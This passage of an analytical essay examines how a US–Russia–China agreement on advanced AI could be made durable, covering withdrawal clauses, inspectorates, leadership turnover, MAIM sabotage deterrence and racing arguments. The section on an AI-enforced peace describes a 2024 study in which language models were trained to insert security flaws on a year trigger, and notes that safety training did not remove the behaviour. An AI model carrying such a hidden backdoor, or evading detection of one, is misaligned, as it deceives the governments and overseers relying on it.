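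Four months' notice would also give the remaining members some protection. In one version of Gan's model, the leading country needs two months to restart its program after a pause, so it would be ready in time if its rival left openly and waited out the notice period. But chip construction could speed up, and a rival that planned to leave could prepare in secret beforehand. A year's notice would make members safer from each other but leave them exposed to an outsider for longer. They could avoid this tradeoff by keeping a long notice period for individual withdrawal and letting all members raise the cap together within days if an outsider came close to it.

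If there were no capable outsider, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since it let any member end it with two years' notice, and Japan did. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless every party consents or the parties meant to allow withdrawal. Omitting the clause would therefore make leaving look worse, but no court could force a nuclear power to stay.

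### Changing the limits without a new treaty

An agreement meant to last decades may need to change its limits. New START required both countries to ratify any amendment in the same way as the original treaty, which took ten months after signing. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, they improve by a factor of 3^(10/12), or about 2.5, in ten months. A lower training cap ratified this way would be out of date before it took effect.

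A technical body could update the cap faster. The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent by letting its members tighten the schedule for phasing out a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The change binds every member without new ratifications. *Treaty Amendment Procedures* explains that some analysts welcome such rules because they avoid the need for consensus, while others fear that countries, especially those with few diplomats, could face obligations they never accepted.

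The largest powers wouldn't accept majority votes on AI either, but they might accept a formula agreed in advance. For example, the cap could fall to a third of its previous level each year unless the members decided otherwise. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would then be about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. The technical body would measure how fast algorithms were actually improving and recommend corrections. Anyone who wanted to stop the tightening would have to persuade the other members. The members would still need an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs, which a formula set in advance couldn't account for.

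### Commissions, inspectors and crisis centers

American and Soviet officials set up a Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss compliance questions in private. It could help when a complaint had a practical solution. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union objected to shelters that the United States had placed over missile silos, and the Americans eventually removed them. The commission was much less useful when one side wouldn't admit what it was doing. The United States spent years complaining about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989.

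New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US-Russian Panel Convenes to Discuss New START Implementation* reported that its first session lasted twelve days. The US State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) explains that the commission could change technical procedures but not the parties' basic rights and obligations. In 2012, for example, the two sides agreed on how to demonstrate the equipment for reading data from missile tests. Either side could also ask the commission to consider whether a new kind of weapon should count under the treaty. A three-power commission on AI would need that right even more, because nobody can list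 in advance every technique that might matter.

The commission could do nothing if one side stayed away. In February 2023, NATO complained that Russia had refused to hold a session within the required time. A future treaty could require meetings to go ahead on a set date even if a member is absent, and allow the others to record and publish the facts. The absent member could still block joint decisions.

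Inspections also need an organization to carry them out. In the sample behind Koremenos's book, 63% of disarmament agreements give an intergovernmental body a formal role in monitoring, compared with fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. For AI, the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose multinational staff inspect nuclear sites and report to a board of 35 governments.

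The model fits only in part, because the agency mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It inspects the five recognized nuclear powers only at sites they volunteer, so it has little experience policing the countries that matter most here. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missiles with their own officers, who trusted what they had seen themselves. A three-power inspectorate could combine the two approaches by sending mixed teams, with at least one inspector from a rival country on every visit to a Chinese, Russian or American site. Permanent staff from other countries could keep the records and equipment in order during a quarrel.

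Withholding funds is a simple way to weaken such a body, and Helfer lists it among the informal ways in which states loosen a commitment. If three governments paid equal shares and one stopped, the inspectorate would lose a third of its income. It could protect itself by collecting dues several years in advance and keeping a reserve. The organization preparing for the treaty banning all nuclear tests shows how durable a technical institution can be. Its members have paid for some 300 monitoring stations even though the treaty has never entered into force. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but said it would keep its stations running.

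Crisis centers should have their own agreement. In June 2023, the United States stopped sending Russia the notices required by New START, but it continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989. Those agreements didn't depend on New START, so the dispute over inspections didn't affect them. New rules on AI incidents would similarly be safer in their own agreement with no end date than in an annex to a treaty that caps computing power.

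### Who decides that someone has cheated?

Under New START, each government judged whether the other was complying. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) is one of a series of annual reports in which the department must either certify that Russia is complying or explain in detail why not. Judging for itself lets each government respond to evidence it can't reveal, but neither side's judgment carries much weight with the other, and both can adjust their judgments to suit their politics.

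An international body would be more neutral, but a great power could still block action on its decisions. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has no vetoes, so it can declare a country in violation by majority vote. It can then report the case to the Security Council, where the great powers do have vetoes. The board reported North Korea in early 2003, but the Council imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea conducted a nuclear test in 2006.

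An agreement can let some actions go ahead unless enough members vote to stop them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. In a three-power agreement, an inspection could similarly proceed unless all three governments opposed it. This would remove the veto over inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Yet no country has ever demanded such an inspection under the chemical convention, perhaps because finding nothing would be embarrassing and the target might demand an inspection in return.

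A country that can't veto rulings can still block the process at another point. The World Trade Organization adopts its judges' rulings unless every member objects, so the losing side can't veto them. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

It therefore helps to separate fact-finding from punishment. Technical staff could report that a data center contained 5,000 undeclared chips and leave governments to decide how to respond. A vote by two of the three powers would be a poor substitute, because each would worry about the other two combining against it. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave punishments out of a treaty deliberately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains none, while a series of coffee agreements spelled them out in detail. Powerful countries may prefer to apply penalties informally,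 when and how they choose.

The agreement could still list limited, reversible responses. After Russia's suspension, the United States withheld data, notices, inspectors' visas and missile test data one step at a time, kept to the central limits, and offered to reverse each measure if Russia returned to compliance. Russia didn't, but the American response avoided turning a dispute about inspections into a race to load more warheads, which immediate withdrawal might have started.

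### Leaders change

An agreement meant to last 40 years would have to survive many leaders. If the three countries changed leaders 14 times in that period, and each new leader had a 5% chance of abandoning the agreement, it would have a 49% chance of surviving (0.95¹⁴). Reducing the risk to 2% per leader would raise that chance to 75%. These figures are invented, and a bad relationship could affect several leaders at once, but they illustrate why it is worth making withdrawal slightly harder.

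A US president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, six votes more than required. To help win those votes, the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

Since 1961, American law has generally barred a president from making a binding promise to limit US forces in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by seeking a law from both houses of Congress, as Nixon did for a temporary limit on missile launchers in 1972. A president can also make a purely political promise, but the next president can drop it at once. Obama didn't submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump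 abandoned it three years later. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement, left it, rejoined it and left again, all without a Senate vote.

An agreement that needs ratification is harder to enter than to leave. The teaching text *Treaty Exit* points out that international law doesn't determine how a state decides to withdraw. Galbraith (2018) writes that American presidents face few legal obstacles to leaving most major agreements, but that leaving important ones has been politically difficult. When Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he needed congressional consent. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without congressional approval. Congress could attach the same condition to a peace agreement, although a president might challenge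 it in court.

Russian ratification requires votes in both houses of parliament, which approved New START in January 2011. The Kremlin now controls the outcome, but parliament has complicated ratification before. In 2000 the lower house made START II conditional on American ratification of 1997 agreements between the two countries on missile defense, according to the US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. START II never took effect. In China, the legislature's standing committee ratifies treaties after the Communist Party leadership has decided.

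Putin and Xi can each make or break a promise without much fear of defeat at home. Both are in their seventies and have removed term limits or found a way around them. If Putin died, the prime minister would become acting president and Russia would hold an election within three months, but the real contest for power would take place in private. China holds no comparable election. A new leader in either country might need the support of generals or security officials who disliked the agreement.

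Formal treaties have nonetheless survived greater upheavals than a change of leader. The United States signed START I with the Soviet Union in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1992 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to take over the Soviet obligations under the treaty, and they carried them out. The treaty's detailed text specified the weapons it covered and set out inspection procedures, which officials in the new states could adopt. A private understanding between two presidents, such as the one on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen, would leave their successors much less to work from.

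### What the public wants

In the United States, most of Trump's voters favored keeping New START's limits in the poll cited by the Quincy Institute. Finke cites surveys suggesting that Americans and Britons would support limits on AI, and notes that there is little data from most other countries. A president could therefore sign an agreement without offending most voters, but voters might not punish a president for leaving one, since few people choose a candidate because of arms control.

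The Levada Center, an independent pollster still working in Russia, found in June 2024 that about a third of Russians thought using nuclear weapons in Ukraine could be justified and about half thought it could not. This suggests some public fear of nuclear war, but it isn't evidence of support for inspections or warhead limits. Some people may also hide their views from pollsters.

Chinese opinion on arms control is harder still to measure, because the authorities restrict independent surveys on security. There is more evidence on AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. A long halt might therefore be less popular in China than in the United States. An agreement that allowed useful commercial AI would be easier for both governments to defend.

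Organized groups may matter more than general public opinion. A peace agreement would clearly hurt weapons manufacturers and AI companies, while its main benefit, avoiding a war, would be hard to see. The inspectorate, the crisis centers and jointly funded safety research would give some officials, scientists and firms a reason to defend the agreement, but they would be only a modest counterweight to the richest technology companies in the world.

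### Could AI systems enforce a permanent peace?

Under a speculative proposal from 2026, a peace agreement would not depend on each new leader choosing to keep it. AI systems acting for rival governments would negotiate a permanent settlement, and an AI system with control over weapons would enforce it. The proposal is a response to the commitment problem. People within a country can rely on contracts because the state will enforce them, but the great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. For similar reasons, the American states created a federal government above themselves, and the members of the European Union gave up some of their powers. A machine that reliably followed agreed rules, and could not be replaced through death or elections, might be able to enforce agreements between the great powers.

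AI could also help governments negotiate while protecting their military secrets. Each government could show its military plans to a machine that both sides had inspected. The machine would check the information and report only whether there was a settlement that both should prefer to war. Each side would learn much less about the other than it would through human inspectors.

The proposal depends on AI systems being able to construct such a deal and on people trusting them enough to accept it. Supporters think armed forces will rely increasingly on AI, so leaders will already trust the systems that recommend the deal. They also expect governments to start with small agreements and add to them, because once they have found an acceptable division of power, they would rather make it permanent than leave it open to challenge.

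Hidden sabotage is more likely to make the deal fail than a government forbidding its AI systems to bargain, or one side valuing the other's losses for their own sake. If the United States and China jointly trained the enforcing system, either might secretly train it to favor one country in a crisis, and engineers can't reliably detect this by examining the system's internal numbers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and one method made it harder to detect.

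Supporters reply that governments don't need certainty. If a government values a fair settlement at 0.5, a sabotaged one at 0 and an uncontrolled race at 0.3, it should accept the settlement as long as it puts the chance of sabotage below 40%. More capable AI might also devise better tests than humans can, or the two countries could hold parts of the system in joint custody.

That calculation becomes less favorable if power is shifting. If the leading country's prospects improve until it values the race at 0.45, it will accept only a 10% chance of sabotage. It would then need much better evidence and might have only months to gather it. Meanwhile, its rival would grow more desperate, and fear could push it to attack, although supporters argue that rising stakes will push both sides to negotiate. People normally trust a new weapons system only after years of testing, and nobody could test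 this one by letting a nuclear war begin. The record so far is also discouraging, since the models in Payne's simulations rarely backed down after a nuclear threat.

Like the end of Plan A, the proposal would conflict with the Lima statement on human control. Governments could first try a weaker version, in which AI systems might draft compromises, search for overlapping interests or compare inspection records while officials made every decision. That would test whether the systems gave fair advice without making anyone's survival depend on them.

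Even an enforcer that worked perfectly could be a disaster if the terms were bad. The settlement would reflect the balance of power when the parties made it. Permanent peace terms written in 1900 would probably have kept most of Africa under colonial rule. If the AI systems served particular leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves and prevent anyone from removing them. Ordinary treaties don't carry this danger, because later governments can break them.

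The parties could reduce the danger by having the machine enforce only weapons limits and leaving borders, governments and laws to human politics. They could also give it a ten-year mandate that lapses unless all three countries renew it. But then any one of them could end the peace by declining to renew, and a country that expected to win the next race would have reason to do so.

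## Would deterrence or a lasting lead keep the peace better?

A country that expects to win the race for advanced AI has little reason to sign an agreement or renew one. Some American writers think a long American lead would keep the peace better than any treaty. Others would rely on rivals threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. Like the negotiated plans, both strategies depend on certain conditions and could fail dangerously. The main proponents of each expect it to lead to some kind of settlement, so whether the peace would last for decades depends partly on that settlement.

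### The case for a lasting lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could therefore be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

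Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold in an AI race, because a lead of a few months might decide the outcome and each side would fear that the other would secretly break the treaty to get ahead. Arms control in the 1980s was more stable because it left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained little.

With a two-year lead, the United States could pause for six months to make its systems safer and still be ahead. Once China saw that it couldn't win, Washington would offer it a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In return, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI.

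This plan works only if the United States gets far ahead, keeps its methods secret, controls what it builds and honors its promise. China must also not attack before the lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner worries about several of these conditions himself. In 2024 he thought China could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, and he expected each side to have strong incentives to strike the other's data centers first.

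His historical examples are also weaker than they look. One is Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Another is an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, but if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. He credits American leadership for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, yet the United States and the Soviet Union promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, when each could already destroy the other. America's nuclear monopoly, the closest precedent for a decisive lead, lasted four years.

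### How far ahead is the United States?

Donald Trump has adopted part of this argument. In September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control AI" (Republic World, *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence*). He opposed international regulation again in Shenzhen in November, but said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). In these remarks he didn't say when the United States might use part of its lead to improve safety or offer China a deal, the steps that make Aschenbrenner's proposal a peace plan.

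Trump said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and, according to CBS News, added that some people say two years. Most measurements show a smaller lead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI compares models on a combined index of many tests. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated the gap for open models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best ones are Chinese.

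| Comparison | Estimated lag behind the leading American models |
|---|---|
| Trump's estimate for China, September 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| Epoch AI's index for Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests of the same model | About 2 months |
| AISI's estimate for open models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

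The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because the testers used different tasks. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that weren't public. CAISI's figure is therefore more credible, even though CAISI is an agency of one of the competitors.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's eight-month lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

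The gap was much wider in hacking, which matters more for military power. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

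Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. If distillation explains much of the progress of Moonshot's Kimi K3, China may find it hard to overtake the United States by this method, but it will also make it hard for the United States to widen its lead.

CAISI's estimate covers only publicly released models, so the American lead could be larger if companies' unreleased models were counted. But even the widest gap in Epoch AI's record, 14 months, is well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wants. A six-month pause for safety would cut an eight-month lead to two months, which Aschenbrenner says would leave no margin for safety.

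### Would the winner control what it built?

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the race would end in disaster whoever won. In 2024 he criticized Amodei's earlier proposal that democracies use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it. He pointed out that regulators require numerical limits on risk for airliners and nuclear reactors, and that no developer can give such a limit for superintelligence.

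Some of Tegmark's critics think a permanent dictatorship is more likely than a loss of control, and that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough. Tegmark answered that even people who believe this should build only AI they can control, since nuclear deterrence already discourages the great powers from conquering each other. But someone could use a controllable system to help design an uncontrollable one, so Tegmark would also restrict the most capable AI assistants.

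Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead would reduce the danger by giving the United States time to make its AI safe. That is reasonable if the lead is two years and the government is willing to use that time for safety. But the measured gaps suggest a much closer race, and he too expects both sides to abandon caution in a close race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. The points show only how supporters of racing rank the outcomes.

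The ranking can change if racing carries a risk of catastrophe. If any race has a chance *r* of leaving both countries with 0, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *r*), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint when *r* is above 25%. At a risk of 40%, racing alone is worth 2.4, and if both countries race, the result is worth 1.2 to each. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. This calculation treats catastrophe as no worse than domination by a rival. A country that thinks extinction is worse should hold back even when it is less confident that its rival will.

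Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival that was certain to race. But they don't think such certainty is justified, and they add that a country's own conduct affects what its rival does. They also doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would necessarily be able to dominate the rest.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A different strategy would use the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from trying to win the AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

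They argue that a state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone may die. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it is finished. A state that expects this shouldn't start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in roughly this position, because data centers are much easier to attack than to defend. They describe a series of increasingly serious steps:

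| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and learn what they are building |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shut down a data center's power or cooling |
| Physical attack | Strike a data center or its power plant with missiles |
| Wider conflict | Attack many data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

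The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other after being attacked. But MAIM shares a weakness that Davidson saw in Plan A, which is that a government may have to carry out its threat, in this case against a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. The punishment is also much milder than nuclear retaliation, because a country can rebuild a data center.

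That difference affects how certain the threat has to be. Let *G* be what a state would gain from dominance, *C* what it would lose if rivals wrecked its project, and *q* the chance that they succeed. The threat deters the state when *qC* is greater than (1 − *q*)*G*, or

q > G / (G + C).

If dominance is worth ten times what a state would lose from a wrecked project, rivals need at least a 91% chance of wrecking the project to deter it. If retaliation would make a nuclear attacker lose 100 times what it hoped to gain, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough. Deterrence by sabotage therefore requires much more certainty than nuclear deterrence does. Threatening targets unrelated to AI would raise *C*, but it would also make every mistake more dangerous.

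*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three precedents for sabotage: the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea got the bomb anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States also considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

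### Red lines, hidden projects and retaliation

It is hard to say which AI projects would justify an attack. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but an AI system becomes dangerous gradually, and a company may build the same system for ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues would judge systems by specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research. They want governments to explain the steps of escalation in advance and use inspections to identify data centers that only serve consumers. These measures would help with clear cases, but governments could still disagree about a laboratory where AI did nine-tenths of the research.

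Under MAIM, a project is at risk if any rival finds it unacceptable, so the most nervous government sets the limit. If the United States, Russia and China each had a 2% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack in 20 years would be about 70% (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Many of those attacks might be minor sabotage, but the victim might see them as more serious.

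Rivals also have to find a project before they can sabotage it. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this is harder than MAIM assumes, because an algorithmic breakthrough may leave few visible signs. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that secrecy on a large scale is impractical. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still reveal it, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

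This answer is convincing for the largest projects but weaker for hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which researchers who studied satellite detection didn't think anyone could rule out. An attacker may also destroy a data center after its owner has copied the model elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if AI comes to need fewer central facilities, trusted AI systems could inspect projects without revealing secrets, but nobody has built an inspector that both sides trust.

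The greatest danger is that sabotage leads to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough, and they recommend building data centers far from cities. They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not calling for attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate, and that missile strikes might be the only option left if covert methods stopped working.

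The results for Kimi K3 strengthen this objection. The country that is behind needs sabotage most, but its AI may be worse at hacking than the leader's AI is at defending networks. Human hackers and spies could make up some of the difference. If they couldn't, China would have to choose between accepting American dominance and firing missiles at a nuclear power.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". They hope that economic growth and better relations would eventually let the powers develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision. They also favor formal understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defense. MAIM is therefore a way to gain time for an agreement on superintelligence, and it needs other agreements, such as those on data centers, to work.

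### Why a leader bargains less

Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China a deal until the United States was clearly winning. Fearon's model of bargaining helps explain why this timing is difficult. Suppose the race is for a prize worth 1 and costs each side 0.1. If the United States has a 60% chance of winning, it should accept any share above 0.5, and China any share above 0.3. If the American chance rises to 80%, the United States will want at least 0.7, while China will settle for anything above 0.1. As the lead grows, the leader demands more and the follower will accept less.

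A deal is still possible in both cases, but the two governments may disagree about the odds. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks China has a 50% chance, they will demand at least 0.7 and 0.4 of the prize, which add up to more than the whole. The gap between Trump's estimate of the lead and the excitement over Kimi K3 suggests such a disagreement is quite possible.

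Public statements fit this pattern. In July 2026 Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The country that is behind gains most from openness, so his remark isn't strong evidence that China would accept limits. Trump has refused to open American AI to China. According to CBS News, he complained after the September summit that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", without saying who "they" were. If he sees calls for restraint as attacks on the American lead, he might see a Chinese proposal to slow down as an attempt to catch up, even if the danger it addressed was real.

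China would also have to trust the American promise not to interfere in its affairs. By the time Washington made that promise, it would be gaining the power to break it, so China would face the commitment problem of a declining state. China could more easily trust an earlier, smaller deal. The United States could share some benefits in advance and accept inspectors, while China kept its nuclear forces out of the deal.

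The best time to negotiate may be while neither side is sure it will win. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the bomb and offered terms that let it keep its weapons until the last stage. By 1972 the two superpowers were roughly equal and could agree to limit missile defenses. A narrowing gap in AI might likewise make Washington more willing to bargain. It could also make Washington less willing, because American companies would argue that safety rules would slow them down just as China was catching up. Axios raised this dilemma when the Chinese model Kimi K3 appeared.

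### Using deterrence to support an agreement

An agreement could make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by defining what would trigger it. If the United States and China had agreed on a limit for training runs, neither would have to guess which projects the other considered a bid for dominance. Inspectors could then look for violations, and the threat of sabotage would give each government a reason to let them in. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument. They expect states to break treaties that aren't backed by force, and they list joint off-switches among the ways to make mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) more stable.

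An agreement would also mean that deterrence required less certainty. If both countries already had the benefits of safe AI and would lose them by cheating, a bid for dominance might be worth only twice what it put at risk. Rivals would then need about a 67% chance of stopping it, instead of 91%. That would still be hard to achieve, but inspections would help.

The penalties could start with reversible steps, such as cutting off chip supplies or switching off part of a data center. Missile strikes would be a poor penalty between nuclear powers, because they could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. Even the milder penalties would require each side to give its rival a list of its data centers, and that list could help the rival choose targets in a crisis.
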